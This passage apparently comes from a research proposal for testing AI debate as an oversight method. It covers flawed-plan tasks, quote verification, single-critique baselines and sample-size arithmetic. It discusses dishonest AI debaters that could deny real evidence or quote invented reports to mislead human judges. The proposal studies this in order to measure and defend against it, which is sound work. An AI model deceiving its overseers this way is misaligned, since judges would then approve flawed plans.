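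The first thing to vary is the task. In the two-option version, the judge sees two plans and says which one has a planted flaw, while each debater defends one of the plans. In the full-plan version, the judge sees a single plan, which is sound half the time, and decides whether to approve it. One debater defends the plan and the other attacks it. In both versions, the judge gets credit for catching a flaw only by also naming it, so lucky guesses don't count. The experimenters would reword the paired plans, because otherwise a judge could find the flaw by looking for the sentence that differs.

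The second is whether software checks the evidence. Debaters can read the file and quote from it in every debate, but software checks their quotes in only half. This would isolate the effect of checking, which Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotes and arguments couldn't do.

Suppose the file for the lead plan includes a report in which the health department attributes a third of local cases to paint. With verified quotes, the attacker can quote that line and the judge knows it is real. With free claims, the defender can say the report doesn't exist, or quote an invented report in which paint is no longer a problem. If the file contains a fact that the plan omits, the attacker can easily demonstrate the omission, which no quote from the plan could reveal. The experiment would show how much this depends on the software that verifies quotes.

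The test would compare debate with direct answering, open consultancy and a single critique. In the single critique, a critic describes the most serious problem it can find, or says there isn't one, and nobody replies.

A single critique may be the hardest baseline for debate to beat. When debate helped the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic's first assessment alone worked about as well. If debate did no better than one critique on plans either, there would be little reason to run the rest of the debate.

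Before recruiting any judges, the experimenters would run the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend, because a critic can't help anyone else find flaws it can't find itself. They would also record the judges' confidence to calculate the agent score difference and see whether honest debaters did better than dishonest ones.

### How many judgments would it take?

Suppose judges catch 60% of the flaws with a single critique, and the experimenters want to be able to detect a rise to 70% with debate. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average, each condition needs

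n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgments. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives about 356 judgments per condition. By comparison, the main result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* came from 92 people who judged a debate.

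Debate, open consultancy and the single critique would each need four conditions, one for each combination of task and evidence. Direct answering would need only two, because it has no debaters whose quotes could be checked. The full design would have 14 conditions and 4,984 judgments.

But the 356 includes only flawed plans. A judge could catch every flaw by rejecting every plan, so the seven full-plan conditions also need sound plans to measure how often judges wrongly reject them. Adding as many sound plans as flawed ones requires 2,492 more judgments, for a total of 7,476, which is more than Khan and colleagues collected from people across all their trials.

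Even that would be too small to answer the main question, which is whether debate helps less when the judge evaluates a full plan instead of choosing between two options. Answering it requires comparing two differences, each with its own random error. If debate adds 20 points with two options and 10 points with a full plan, detecting the change takes roughly 700 judgments on flawed plans in each of the four conditions, about twice as many as before.

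The judgments also have to be independent, and they won't be if many people judge the same plan. If each plan gets m judgments and the correlation between judgments of the same plan is r, the experimenters must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)r.

With ten judgments per plan and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the number of judgments needed from 356 to about 676. Using more plans with fewer judgments each reduces the multiplier, but writing good plans with realistic files and expert-checked flaws is probably the most expensive part of the experiment.

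AI judges could make the experiment affordable by covering all 14 conditions first. Their results could show which differences are worth pursuing. People would then judge only debates and single critiques, in the two most informative settings. One is two options with verified quotes, which resembles the experiments that worked. The other is full plans with free claims, which resembles the problem people actually have. With 700 flawed plans in each of these four conditions, and 700 sound plans in each of the two full-plan conditions, this comes to 4,200 human judgments before any correction for repeated plans. Because the two settings differ in both task and evidence, the human results wouldn't show which of these caused a change. The only evidence on that would come from the AI judges, and people might respond differently.

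If some of the plans were for small machine learning experiments, the researchers could also carry them out within days. They would need to run a random sample of both approved and rejected plans, including ones with no planted flaw. They could then see whether the judges' verdicts predicted the results, and whether the debates had revealed problems that the researchers had missed.
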